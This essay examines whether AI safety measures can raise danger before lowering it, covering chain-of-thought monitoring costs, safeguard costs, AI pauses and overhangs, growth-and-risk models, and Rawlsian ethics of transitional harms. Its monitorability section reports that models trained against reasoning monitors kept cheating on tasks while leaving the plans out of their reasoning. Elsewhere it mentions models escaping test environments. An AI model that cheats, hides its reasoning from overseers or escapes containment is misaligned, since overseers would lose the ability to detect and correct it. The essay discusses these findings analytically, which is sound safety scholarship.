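The performance loss on benchmarks depends heavily on the task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports an experiment with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model's score fell by 3.5 points on producing structured data and 30 points on a routing task. Any loss on extracting information was too small to detect, so a test of extraction alone would have missed the other losses.

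### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

People who oversee a reasoning model can read its written reasoning, often with the help of another AI model, and look for signs of misbehaviour such as a plan to cheat on a task. Developers can also penalise the model in training whenever such a plan appears. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that this improves behaviour at first, but that with enough training the model may keep misbehaving and leave the plan out of its reasoning.

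Suppose that a model cheats on 100 tasks out of 10,000 and that overseers catch 90 of the cases by reading its reasoning. After training that penalises signs of cheating in the reasoning, the model cheats on 40 tasks, but its reasoning reveals only 10 of them. Total cheating has fallen by more than half, but undetected cheating has tripled from 10 cases to 30. In this hypothetical example, a developer who looks only at behaviour could mistake the change for an improvement. Forrester warned about this pattern, in which a measure helps at first but later does harm.

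OpenAI says it keeps automated graders, the models that score another model's work during training, from seeing that model's reasoning. The company gives up an easy way to improve behaviour now so that it can still learn something from the reasoning later.

The practice of hiding a model's reasoning from graders has already failed by accident at least once. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI looked for signs that this had made the reasoning less informative, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its reassuring analysis. The analysis offers some reassurance about those runs, but it doesn't establish how much more grading a model could undergo before its reasoning became less informative to overseers.

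Readable reasoning can also take extra computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model takes more computation to run, a difference OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Cheaper computing would reduce that tax, but developers would still have to forgo training against the reasoning for as long as such training teaches models to conceal things.

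Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how long the reasoning stays informative. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at its current scale does not seem to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. It has also released many of its tests and added results for older models back to o3, so other developers can check whether this remains true.

### Where the savings came from

AI models and computers have become cheaper for almost every purpose, so a safeguard could become cheaper without anyone improving it. In the table from Cunningham and colleagues, computation fell by a factor of about 43 between the design that used the most and the final one. Roughly a factor of 3 came from an updated classifier model and more efficient software for running it, and the remaining factor of about 14 came from screening in two stages and from the probe. Better models in general therefore explain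 only a small part of the saving, although the probe also drew on Anthropic's wider research into how models work internally.

General progress can't explain any of the recovery in the reasoning studies. Xie and colleagues used the same model and safety examples each time, and changed only whether the model had rephrased the examples. The 30 points they recovered on DirectRefusal came from a better safety training method.

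So these costs fell because people worked on reducing them. A company that kept its 2025 classifiers and waited would have saved some money as models improved, but it would have missed most of the reduction. The argument that a safeguard's cost is temporary is much stronger if a team is working on a cheaper version.

A company's total spending on safeguards may still rise, because more capable models need more of them. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its monitoring of unreleased models, adding classifiers that read their internal activity and automated investigators that follow up on alerts. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as substantial. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process that triggered it, so researchers will also lose work in progress to some false alarms.

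## How can a safety measure raise the danger itself?

A safety measure may also add to the danger it was supposed to reduce. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued early on, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), that slowing AI would do this. The fullest balanced account is a 2026 essay by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity. He favours capability restraint (deliberately slowing or limiting the growth of AI capabilities) but thinks some forms of it could do more harm than good.

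A safety measure that adds danger fits the pattern of making things worse before making them better only if the added danger is temporary. Some of the dangers described would be temporary, but others could be permanent.

### The jump after a pause

An overhang is computing power or know-how that builds up unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. If governments forbid companies to train more capable models but leave chip makers alone, chips will keep improving, and when the ban ends, developers can train with far more computing power than anyone used before it. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.

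At that rate, Anthropic's six-week delay adds only about 3 per cent, and a year's delay adds about 32 per cent. A company that keeps buying chips while it waits will build up a larger overhang, but overhang is mainly an objection to long pauses.

The jump after a pause is dangerous because it is fast, even if it takes AI no further than it would have gone without the pause. Suppose AI would otherwise climb from level 1 to level 5 in four years, one level a year. With a four-year pause and then six months of catching up, it reaches level 5 half a year later than it would have. Everyone has a little more time to prepare, but each step takes only about six weeks, so researchers barely get to study a level 3 system before level 4 arrives. Belrose thinks this matters more than the extra half-year, because when progress is gradual, people can use well-tested AI systems to help align the next, slightly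 stronger ones.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post by the AI research group AI Impacts, looks for precedents. Its researcher examined several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where something outside the field interrupted steady growth and progress then quickly returned to the old trend, but found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 when war turned industry to other work. Engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Records then rose very fast for two years, but never quite reached the old trend and soon stalled again. A commenter on the post suggests the American navy between the world wars as another partial case.

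The study offers some explanations for this. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When scientists ended their 1974 ban on experiments with recombinant DNA, for instance, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and talented people also leave a field that has been shut down, and suppliers have less reason to improve a product once a major customer stops buying it.

These explanations fit a long government ban better than they fit the pauses of 2026. OpenAI's September pause ended too soon for investors or researchers to leave, and a company that stops training still needs chips to run the models it sells. A short pause therefore preserves the conditions for an overhang but leaves little time for one to grow. An overhang would have plenty of time to grow during a long ban, though the ban may also slow the chip progress that would create it.

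Carlsmith prefers rules that require developers to show they meet a safety standard at each new level before moving to the next, rather than a single long pause, so that no large surplus builds up. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage such an orderly process. She expects that pressure to lift a pause all at once would grow as countries outside the agreement caught up.

Know-how can accumulate too. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that if developers avoided training models on human feedback, people would underestimate what those models could do, which would slow progress now but make it faster later. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture calls this argument dangerous and replies that progress compounds, so a small acceleration today could bring the first lethal system much sooner. Who is right depends on how much of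 the delayed progress would later happen suddenly, and the land speed record suggests that some of it would not.

The danger from an overhang is temporary, because growth slows to its usual pace once developers have used up the surplus. That danger comes after the pause, and people may be safer during the pause than they would have been without it. A pause that creates an overhang therefore resembles Forrester's housing policies, which help at first and harm later.

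### Learning from real systems

Belrose's other main worry is that a pause would make alignment research worse. People rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they watch it misbehave, correct it and try again. If developers stop building stronger models, researchers have to test their ideas on systems that may differ in important ways from the ones they will eventually need to align.

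Her evidence is what she calls the last "pause", the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study. She thinks their theories achieved little and some misled the field. The comparison is weak, because researchers in a pause today would still have the best models of 2026 and could spend years on them without running out of things to test.

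Events since 2023 have both supported and weakened her argument. She wrote that researchers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well" and would learn little more from it. Since then, stronger models have escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations. Nobody could have studied those failures on GPT-4, which supports her case for learning from stronger systems, but the failures also make her confidence about alignment look premature. She also argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, is almost impossible to trick because it acts on everything inside the model. In 2025, OpenAI found that models can learn to leave bad plans out of their written reasoning, which suggests that training can also teach concealment.

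How much learning a pause prevents depends on what it stops. While training was on hold, OpenAI's testers used existing models to find holes in its security. Holding back a release, however, keeps a developer from learning what large numbers of people do with a system. Anthropic, for example, used real Claude.ai traffic to see how badly its first classifiers suited ordinary users.

Carlsmith would let alignment research on real systems continue during a slowdown, including research done by AI systems, and he sees that research as the main purpose of slowing down. Belrose, who thinks alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, predicts that governments would make safety researchers apply for approval, slowing their work the way drug regulators slow medical research.

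The harm from delaying research is usually temporary, since the research can resume. It lasts longer if a pause ends in a jump in AI capabilities, because researchers then never get time to work with the intermediate systems.

### Development by less careful people

A pause can also give the lead to less careful developers. In *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten summary of a 2023 debate, Scott Alexander describes the worry that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey. If enforcement is poor, the pause slows those companies but not the others.

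Belrose describes how a pause in only one country might raise the danger. In this scenario, the researchers who care least about safety take jobs with foreign companies, perhaps working remotely. Illegal laboratories rent computers abroad. Other governments spend more on AI, hoping to get ahead while they can.

A pause by the leading developers can raise the danger only if the developers who carry on are less careful and are close enough behind to take the lead before the pause ends. They must also be able to advance without copying the leaders. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did, which is a reason to doubt that they could advance on their own.

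A developer with a lead can slow down without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as the lead lasts. The developer can get more time by lengthening the lead first. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports a proposal from the think tank IFP that the United States extend its AI lead to gain time to manage the risks of automated AI research. If the United States did this by developing AI faster, it would accept more danger now in return for more time later.

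Even an international agreement might not stop a secret project. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. A project with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months, to catch up with a leader who has paused. A project with a hundredth needs about 53 months.

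These figures are rough. The estimate's margin of error runs from five to 14 months per halving, so the first figure could be anywhere between 17 and 47 months. A pause would probably slow progress in algorithms, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, though automated research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could hold off dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but he is much less hopeful about holding them off for decades.

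Approving new models could also leak American methods to China. To show an international body that its next system is safe, the United States might have to explain how the system works, and some of the inspectors might report to China. If the methods reached secret Chinese projects, the safety check would reduce how long the pause can last.

The best reply to all this is that states have held back before. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds a surprisingly varied record of delay and restraint, including with technologies that seemed strategically promising and almost inevitable at the time. It adds that we probably underestimate how often this happens, because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study. This record makes restraint more plausible in general, but it doesn't show whether restraint would work for AI.

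The pauses of 2026 are a poor test of whether pausing moves work to other developers, because they were voluntary and mostly lasted weeks. Google would presumably have released its autumn models anyway, so those releases don't show that work moved there from Anthropic or OpenAI.

A country that loses its lead during a pause does not get it back when the pause ends, so the harm can last, especially if the new leader uses powerful AI to secure its position. Some defenders of a national pause call it a stop-gap that would make stronger international rules possible. Belrose replied in a comment on her essay that calling it a stop-gap does not make those rules any more likely, and asked whether the pause would be worse than no pause if the rules never came.

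### Power for whoever enforces the restraint

If all developers had to show restraint, careless ones could not take over, but someone would have to enforce the restraint. Enforcement within a country need not concentrate power dangerously. Carlsmith points out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could approve or forbid training without owning a model.

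No neutral body exists that rival countries would trust with their secrets. The countries might merge their work into one joint project, or a dominant state might use military superiority to make the others comply. Either way, whoever decides which AI systems people may build would also control the most powerful ones. The surveillance could also be alarming, because inspectors can look for large data centres but would have to watch researchers everywhere to be sure that nobody was improving algorithms in secret.

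Belrose opposes even a successful global pause, because she thinks the government needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny too likely. International inspectors have monitored nuclear programmes for decades without gaining that kind of power. But Carlsmith expects AI enforcement would have to be more intrusive, because the commercial and military rewards for breaking the rules are so large.

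Rivals may also react before any state has such power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that other states may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat. This complicates the plan to gain time by extending the American lead, since a longer lead may frighten rivals more. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce the risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

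The best counterargument is that AI may concentrate power in a company or a government even if nobody restrains it, and a slower pace would give societies more time to build checks and balances. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting dates when those bodies' powers expire. But he also notes that a pause may give power more time to concentrate, whereas technical knowledge is unlikely to get worse during the wait. He leaves open whether restraint would help or harm on balance.

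This is the least likely of these harms to be temporary. An expiry date binds an enforcer only while someone else can make the enforcer obey it. Supporters who describe the enforcer's power as a temporary harm therefore have to explain who would take that power away, and how.

### The climb argument

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) give a more general reason to think that safety measures could be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. We should not give it to her, because it would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

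Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly fail at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

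It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the premises look plausible but the conclusion doesn't. They exclude measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make later failures more dangerous.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise, hoping that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Against the optimists, they argue that safety depends on fallible people and devices and gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a short lapse could still be disastrous.

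Other measures would reduce the damage from a failure, as a net does for a falling climber. The philosophers doubt that such measures could keep pace with growing danger, and say the measures may also make the timing of failure less predictable. That can raise the expected damage even if the average time to failure stays the same. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. A failure that is equally likely in year 5 or year 15 does either 25 or 225 units, which averages 125.

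A third group says we should look beyond the first failure, because people may learn from it or the benefits of AI may outweigh it. The philosophers also raise a case that counts against their own view. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but we should obviously save it anyway. They reply that with AI we cannot be sure the later disasters are coming, and that a small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a large one. They concede that such cases are complicated.

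The argument depends mainly on its second premise. The terrorist case is a counterexample, because the first attack is larger but fewer people die. The premise holds for the climber because she is certain to fall and her fall ends the climb.

Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of damage and a late one does 5. Safety measures that only postpone the failure are harmful. But if they also give us a 90 per cent chance of never having one, the expected damage is half a unit. They are worth adopting whenever the chance of a late failure is below one in five. If a late failure is 1,000 times as bad as an early one, that chance has to be below one in 1,000, so Cappelen and colleagues are right to demand very reliable safety when the possible damage is vast.

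But this calculation still assumes that AI developers stop after an early failure. If they resume after a disaster, we can get both the small failure and the large one. An early failure helps only if it persuades them to stop or to become much more careful. The incidents of 2026 led OpenAI to pause training, though they were far less severe than a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Developers can therefore learn from near misses while still doing all they can to prevent disasters.

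The argument applies best to safeguards that make it acceptable to build or release more powerful AI, such as better filters against misuse. It gives no reason to reject limits on how powerful AI becomes, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence of their view. Where the argument applies, the safeguard helps at first but causes harm later, and that harm may be permanent.

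### Speeding up through a dangerous period

Some economists argue that faster growth can make civilisation safer, though it raises the danger at first. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) suggests that we may live in a "time of perils", when we are able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend what it takes to be safe. If so, growing faster gets us through it sooner.

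Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with a simple version. The yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation depends only on how advanced technology is, and society passes through each level of technology once. The total risk is then the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and Ȧ is the speed of progress. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), and doubling the speed at every level halves X.

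Suppose the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent in the first stage of technology, 1 per cent in the second and 0.5 per cent in the third, then zero after that. A slow society spends 40 years in each stage, and a fast one spends 20.

| Year | Chance the slow society has survived | Chance the fast society has survived |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 90% |
| 40 | 82% | 74% |
| 60 | 67% | 67% |
| 80 | 55% | 67% |
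| 120 | 45% | 67% |

The fast society reaches the most dangerous stage first, and by year 40 it is less likely than the slow society to have survived. In year 60 the two are equally likely to have survived. The fast society becomes safe that year, while the slow society is only halfway through the most dangerous stage.

Stopping altogether is fatal in this model, because a constant yearly risk, however small, eventually destroys any civilisation. But a society that stops at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year still has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. That could well be true over a century, but over a long enough future, going on is always better in the model, provided that safety follows the peak.

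Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the risk eventually falls because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. This rise and fall in risk is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who described a similar curve for inequality.

In their model, society chooses to consume a share x of what its technology A allows, and the yearly risk is proportional to A^α x^β, where β is larger than α. Suppose α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the risk doubles. If society halves x as technology doubles, people consume as much as before and the risk falls by half. A richer society can therefore reduce risk without consuming less than it did, and it will do so if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough.

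*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 paper, objects that such results depend on an assumed equation with little evidence. Wealth may also fail to improve safety for political reasons. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that states, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent risk from falling as the model predicts.

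The result depends on the assumption that faster growth brings safety forward along with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the case where safety improves at a rate that faster technological progress does not change. They show that if danger grows slowly enough, the total risk stays finite and civilisation may survive. But if technology speeds up so much that danger outpaces safety, the total risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero, so the dip has no break-even point. Speeding up AI without also speeding up alignment research could have this effect.

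The argument is also weaker for one-off risks that come from taking a step than for ongoing risks that come from living with a technology. Launch risk, the chance that deploying a very capable AI system ends in catastrophe, is a one-off risk. Making the same launches sooner leaves their total risk unchanged if each launch is equally dangerous whenever it happens, but increases it if haste makes each launch more dangerous.

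Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version therefore looks for the growth rate that minimises risk, which its abstract describes as typically positive and possibly high. 2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026) quotes a passage from the paper that explains why faster growth may reduce risk only up to a point. If doubling the pace of experiments quadruples the yearly risk they create, for example, society finishes them in half the time but runs twice the total risk from them.

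## When may a just policy take a step backwards?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a society can improve its chance of survival by accepting more danger for a few decades. The model doesn't settle whether the society may impose that danger on the people alive during that time. Political philosophers have studied this question mainly for unjust societies that are trying to become just, and most start from John Rawls's work.

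### Rawls's three tests

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) divides his subject into ideal and nonideal theory. Ideal theory describes a fully just society, assuming that its members comply with the principles of justice and that it is not too poor or troubled to put them into practice. Nonideal theory covers what to do when people act unjustly or circumstances put full justice out of reach. Rawls works on ideal theory first because he thinks reformers need a goal. He says they should then remove injustices as far as circumstances allow, beginning with the most serious, though he admits that judging seriousness is largely a matter of intuition.

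Philosophers also use "ideal theory" and "non-ideal theory" for other contrasts. In *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, Valentini distinguishes a debate about what people owe when others don't do their share from a debate about how realistic the principles of justice should be. The question of when a policy may take a step backwards belongs mainly to a further debate, about whether philosophers should describe a perfect society at all or look only for improvements.

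In *The Law of Peoples*, his later book on international justice, Rawls treats nonideal theory as a set of "questions of transition". He asks how decent countries can help a world that contains aggressive and desperately poor states become one in which every society follows just principles. Their policies must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective.

Suppose these countries want a dictator to stop persecuting his subjects. Bombing his cities until he gives in might work, but it isn't permissible. A boycott by every country on earth would be permissible and probably effective, but nobody could organise it. A letter of protest is permissible and easy to send, but he will ignore it. Rawls thinks that public criticism has some influence on such regimes but that other countries may also have to refuse them economic help.

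None of the tests requires every step to be an improvement. Rawls expects progress to come "usually in gradual steps", which leaves open whether one of them may go backwards.

### When Rawls would restrict liberty

Rawls argues that in a just society, basic liberties such as freedom of conscience take priority over equal opportunity and economic gains. He calls this ranking lexical because it works like a dictionary, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B. No increase in wealth makes up for a loss of basic liberty, and a government may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty. If a restriction gives everyone less of one liberty, it must strengthen the whole system of liberties. Conscription to defend a free country can meet this condition. If a restriction gives some people less liberty than others, the people with less must find the arrangement acceptable.

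Rawls designed the ranking for favourable conditions, and he allows exceptions where people cannot yet exercise their liberties effectively. In section 82, he writes that a society may deny equal liberties only when it has to, "to change the quality of civilization so that in due course everyone can enjoy" them. This is the closest he comes to a rule for steps backwards, and it is strict. The restriction must be necessary, not just helpful. It must also lead to everyone having the liberties it takes away, so a government can't permanently deprive one group to free the rest.

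The rule has a gap, because Rawls accepts that people may need certain social conditions and a certain standard of living before they can make full use of their liberties. A government could therefore claim that it bans strikes to make the country rich enough for freedom, and the phrase "in due course" sets no deadline. In Section 39, Rawls partly addresses this by requiring reformers to make sure their course of change will eventually produce conditions that no longer justify the restrictions. A government fails this requirement if it promises freedom after growth but meanwhile closes the courts and newspapers that people would need to claim that freedom.

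Restricting some liberties is harder to justify than restricting others. In the eighteenth century, Edmund Burke argued that Parliament could represent people who had no vote. Rawls calls this unrealistic but thinks it may have had some validity at the time, because conditions then might have justified unequal political power. They did not justify slavery, serfdom or religious intolerance. If a society can't establish every liberty at once, he thinks it should establish the more central ones first if it can.

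Rawls's most surprising example, also in section 39, concerns prisoners of war. He imagines city-states that have always killed their captives but now agree by treaty to enslave them instead. He thinks this form of slavery may be less unjust than killing captives, and he defends it as an advance if the masters do not treat the slaves too severely. It matters to his argument that everyone runs the risk of capture, that the free citizens of roughly equal cities accept the treaty, and that nobody inherits slavery. He expects the cities to abandon the practice in time, because exchanging prisoners would suit them better.

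The treaty in this example makes captives better off from the first day, because they would otherwise be killed, so it does not involve a step backwards. Suppose instead that the cities already exchanged prisoners, and wanted to enslave them for one generation to secure a lasting peace. The captives would then be worse off than before, and Rawls's defence would not cover this. He says it is practically certain that slavery in its familiar forms is tolerable only when it relieves an even worse injustice.

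*The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* finds paradoxes in the trades Rawls allows. He accepts extra votes for educated citizens if the resulting better government makes uneducated citizens' other liberties sufficiently secure. He also accepts some strict-liability laws, under which courts can punish people who were not at fault, if the laws protect more liberty than they take away. Both examples show how much his rule depends on forecasts, though neither is a transitional measure. A government acting in good faith can restrict a great deal of liberty if it overestimates the future gain in liberty.

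### Peaks and paths

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), the philosopher A. John Simmons proposed a reading of Rawls's distinction between ideal and nonideal theory, which Hendrix (2010) sets out in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*. On this reading, a policy counts as possible and effective only as part of a strategy for ending all injustice. Reformers may therefore have to choose a policy that is worse in the short term if the alternatives would make that goal permanently unreachable.

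It also follows that a real improvement can be a mistake. Imagine a country that ends the exclusion of an ethnic minority by reserving half the seats in parliament for each of its two ethnic groups. The minority gains at once, but politicians have a permanent reason to keep the groups apart. If a slower reform would have led to a parliament in which ethnicity no longer mattered, it is the better choice on Simmons's reading, even though the minority would wait longer for its seats.

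This is hard to reconcile with Rawls's rule, which Simmons keeps, that reformers should deal with more serious injustices before less serious ones. The surest path to full justice may leave a very serious injustice until late, and reformers would then have to choose between helping its victims now and staying on the path.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that reformers don't need to know what perfect justice looks like. As Wiens (2014) summarises the argument in *Against Ideal Guidance*, we can tell that Mount McKinley is higher than Kilimanjaro without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Knowing what perfect justice looks like also wouldn't be enough to rank real societies, because they fall short of it in different ways and we would still have to decide how much each shortfall matters.

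Simmons replies that we need to know about Everest if we want to reach the highest peak and not just a higher one. Climbing Kilimanjaro brings us no closer to the top of Everest, because we have to come down before we can get there. He allows that a rough idea of the destination will do for a while, since we can set off for the Himalayas and choose between Everest and K2 when we reach India.

Simmons is right that comparing only the next step can leave a society stuck, but we can also compare whole courses of events. Suppose a country stands at 4 on some agreed scale of justice. One reform would take it to 6 and keep it there, while another would take it to 3 for ten years and then to 9. We can prefer the second reform without any idea of what a 10 would be like, so Sen's method can also favour a step backwards when used this way. We need a reliable forecast that the country will get from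 3 to 9, and a description of perfect justice doesn't supply one.

Wiens goes further than Sen. He points out that a travel guide to Argentina can be useful even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an enjoyable trip, so Sen has not shown that ideals are useless. Wiens tries to show that they are by examining the parts of political theories. Each theory starts from basic values, such as liberty or security, which his later paper, *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, describes as what we look for when we judge a possible state of affairs. Each also contains assumptions about the facts that limit how far a society can realise those values together. Principles for how people should act come last, and the best ones are those that realise the values most fully, given the facts.

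If that is right, the principles for a perfect society solve a different problem from the one reformers face. A driver may have worked out the fastest route with every road open. If a bridge closes, she still wants to arrive soon, so she goes back to the map and looks for the fastest route that remains. The old route doesn't help her choose. In the same way, reformers can go back to the values and the facts as they are, and the ideal adds nothing to them.

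Simmons could say that reformers want to reopen the bridge. Wiens answers that we can't justify expecting the ideal to be the right target. Gerald Gaus, another philosopher, adds that we know least about the societies that differ most from our own. David Schmidtz answers more bluntly that there is no such thing as full justice to aim for. Wiens concedes that an ideal may still inspire people to pursue achievable reforms.

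The dispute matters less for steps backwards than it may seem. To defend a present loss, even someone who accepts Simmons's account has to show that the loss leads to the end state, as well as describe how good that state would be. To show this, she needs to know how societies change.

### What blocks the path

Hendrix argues that reformers need a theory of power, because they can't choose a good path without knowing what obstacles they face. He compares three theories, which have different implications for how to treat temporary losses.

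If John Stuart Mill was right, the main obstacle is custom. People keep old ideas because they have never examined them. These ideas are easiest to change when only a minority holds them or when they clearly contradict people's other beliefs. On this view, a temporary limit on free discussion would be an especially bad step backwards, since people need discussion to find out that they are wrong.

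Karl Marx thought that beliefs mostly follow the needs of the economy. For instance, he connected the growing rights of women in his day with the demand for workers. If he was right, long-held beliefs can change quickly once production no longer depends on them, while exposing a contradiction may achieve nothing. A sacrifice will then pay off only if economic forces push in the same direction, and a later change in the economy can undo its gains.

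Hendrix leans towards Michel Foucault, who studied how prisons, schools and other institutions shape what people know and how they behave. Institutions survive by training people to keep them going, whether or not they benefit society. Hendrix applies this point to reformers. A long-term plan for justice takes many people working together for years, and they will develop their own methods, vocabulary and obsessions. The staff of an agency that runs a temporary restriction could come to believe sincerely that the country still needs it.

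He therefore recommends that we reduce the injustices we already know how to reduce and leave the ideal for later. He agrees with Simmons that nonideal theory makes sense only as a way of reaching an ideal. But he compares the ideal to a unified theory of physics, which would explain gravity and the nuclear forces together. Individual explanations depend on it logically, but society spends little on looking for it directly, because physicists don't yet have the evidence to begin.

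Hendrix adds that people suffer most in the valleys and less as they climb. Before leading anyone down from a modest peak, we would want to know that they can climb the next one, preferably because some brave explorers have already done it. The highest peak may also move when technology changes, so a society could suffer through the descent and then find that it has crossed to the wrong mountain. Hendrix suspects that nobody can stop such changes. That is probably too pessimistic, since states have held back promising technologies before, but a peak could still move even if they sometimes succeed.

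### What no end state can justify

A plan that would work still has to be permissible. Hendrix notes that neither Rawls nor Simmons defines this test very precisely, but *The Law of Peoples* partly clarifies it through the example of war. Rawls writes that cost-benefit analysis and other reasoning from ends to means must stay within certain limits, one of which protects civilians from direct attack. He calls the fire-bombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki very grave wrongs, and his judgment doesn't depend on whether they shortened the war.

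He makes one exception, for what he calls a supreme emergency. At some point in the Second World War, Britain might have been entitled to bomb German cities, but only if it was sure the bombing would do substantial good. Most policies, in his view, need only be likely to work, so the standard of proof rises with the seriousness of the wrong.

After a war, he would let the victors temporarily limit the defeated country's freedom in foreign policy. But they may not hold the population as slaves or serfs, and they must allow it full liberty in due time. He also warns that people remember how an enemy fought and ended the war, and that these memories may help cause the next one. A wrong committed to reach the end state can therefore make it harder to reach.

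These limits rest on an idea that philosophers call the separateness of persons. At the start of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls writes that each person has an "inviolability" which even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override. He is arguing against utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most total welfare. Someone who goes to the dentist suffers now and benefits later, but when a government makes one person suffer so that another will benefit, no single person has traded a smaller good for a larger one, even if total welfare rises by the same amount.

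The same objection applies to break-even points. The measure in the earlier worked example breaks even after nine years, but a woman who dies at the end of year 5 has lost 6 units of welfare and gained only 2. Other people's later gains do not compensate her. This is why old and young people may disagree about how long a delay is acceptable.

Rawls protects people's freedom and their standing as equal citizens, but he does not object to a tax that makes a rich person poorer. A ban on all losses for the benefit of others would rule out almost every reform, because almost every reform leaves somebody worse off. The separateness of persons therefore rules out some losses entirely, and for others it requires us to ask who bears them and on what terms.

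Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, took a harder line. He held that nobody may violate a person's rights, even to prevent more violations of the same rights. But as Arvan points out in *Nonideal Justice as Nonideal Fairness*, he too allowed for a transition. Nozick thought a just state should do little more than protect people and their property. He also thought past injustices might be so great that a larger state was necessary "in the short run" to correct them, which by his own standards is a step backwards.

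### Consent and compensation

A surgeon may cut a patient open because the patient has agreed. Governments rarely have everyone's agreement, so their defenders look for a substitute, often the claim that people will be grateful afterwards.

Rawls explains why people's later approval isn't enough to justify changing their minds by force. In his example, a psychological process could convert two people of sound mind and different religions to each other's faith against their will. Both would later accept their new beliefs sincerely, but we still may not do it. We may override someone's wishes for her own good only when her reason or will has evidently failed, and even then we have to follow the principles of justice and what we know of her more lasting aims. Otherwise anyone able to change people's minds by force could justify doing so. A government that controls the schools and the press for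 20 years should therefore not get much credit for being popular at the end.

Agreement in advance carries more weight when everyone faces the same danger, as in the treaty on prisoners. Suppose a flood barrier will protect 100 households, but the builders must demolish one house, chosen by lot. Each household has good reason to agree, because it runs only a small risk of losing its home and will almost certainly keep it dry. If everyone already knows which house must go, its owner has no such reason, and the other 99 households will have to offer her something.

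Rawls assumes that we must always compensate those who have less liberty and judge the arrangement from their point of view. Compensation works well for lost houses and income, but badly for years in prison and not at all for people who die before receiving it.

Arvan argues that we cannot use ideal theory to decide how to share such costs, because many of them would never arise in an ideal society. His example is the 2010 American health care reform, which made insurers and businesses take on the costs of people in poor health. Some of those people might have been healthier if the country had always had a just system.

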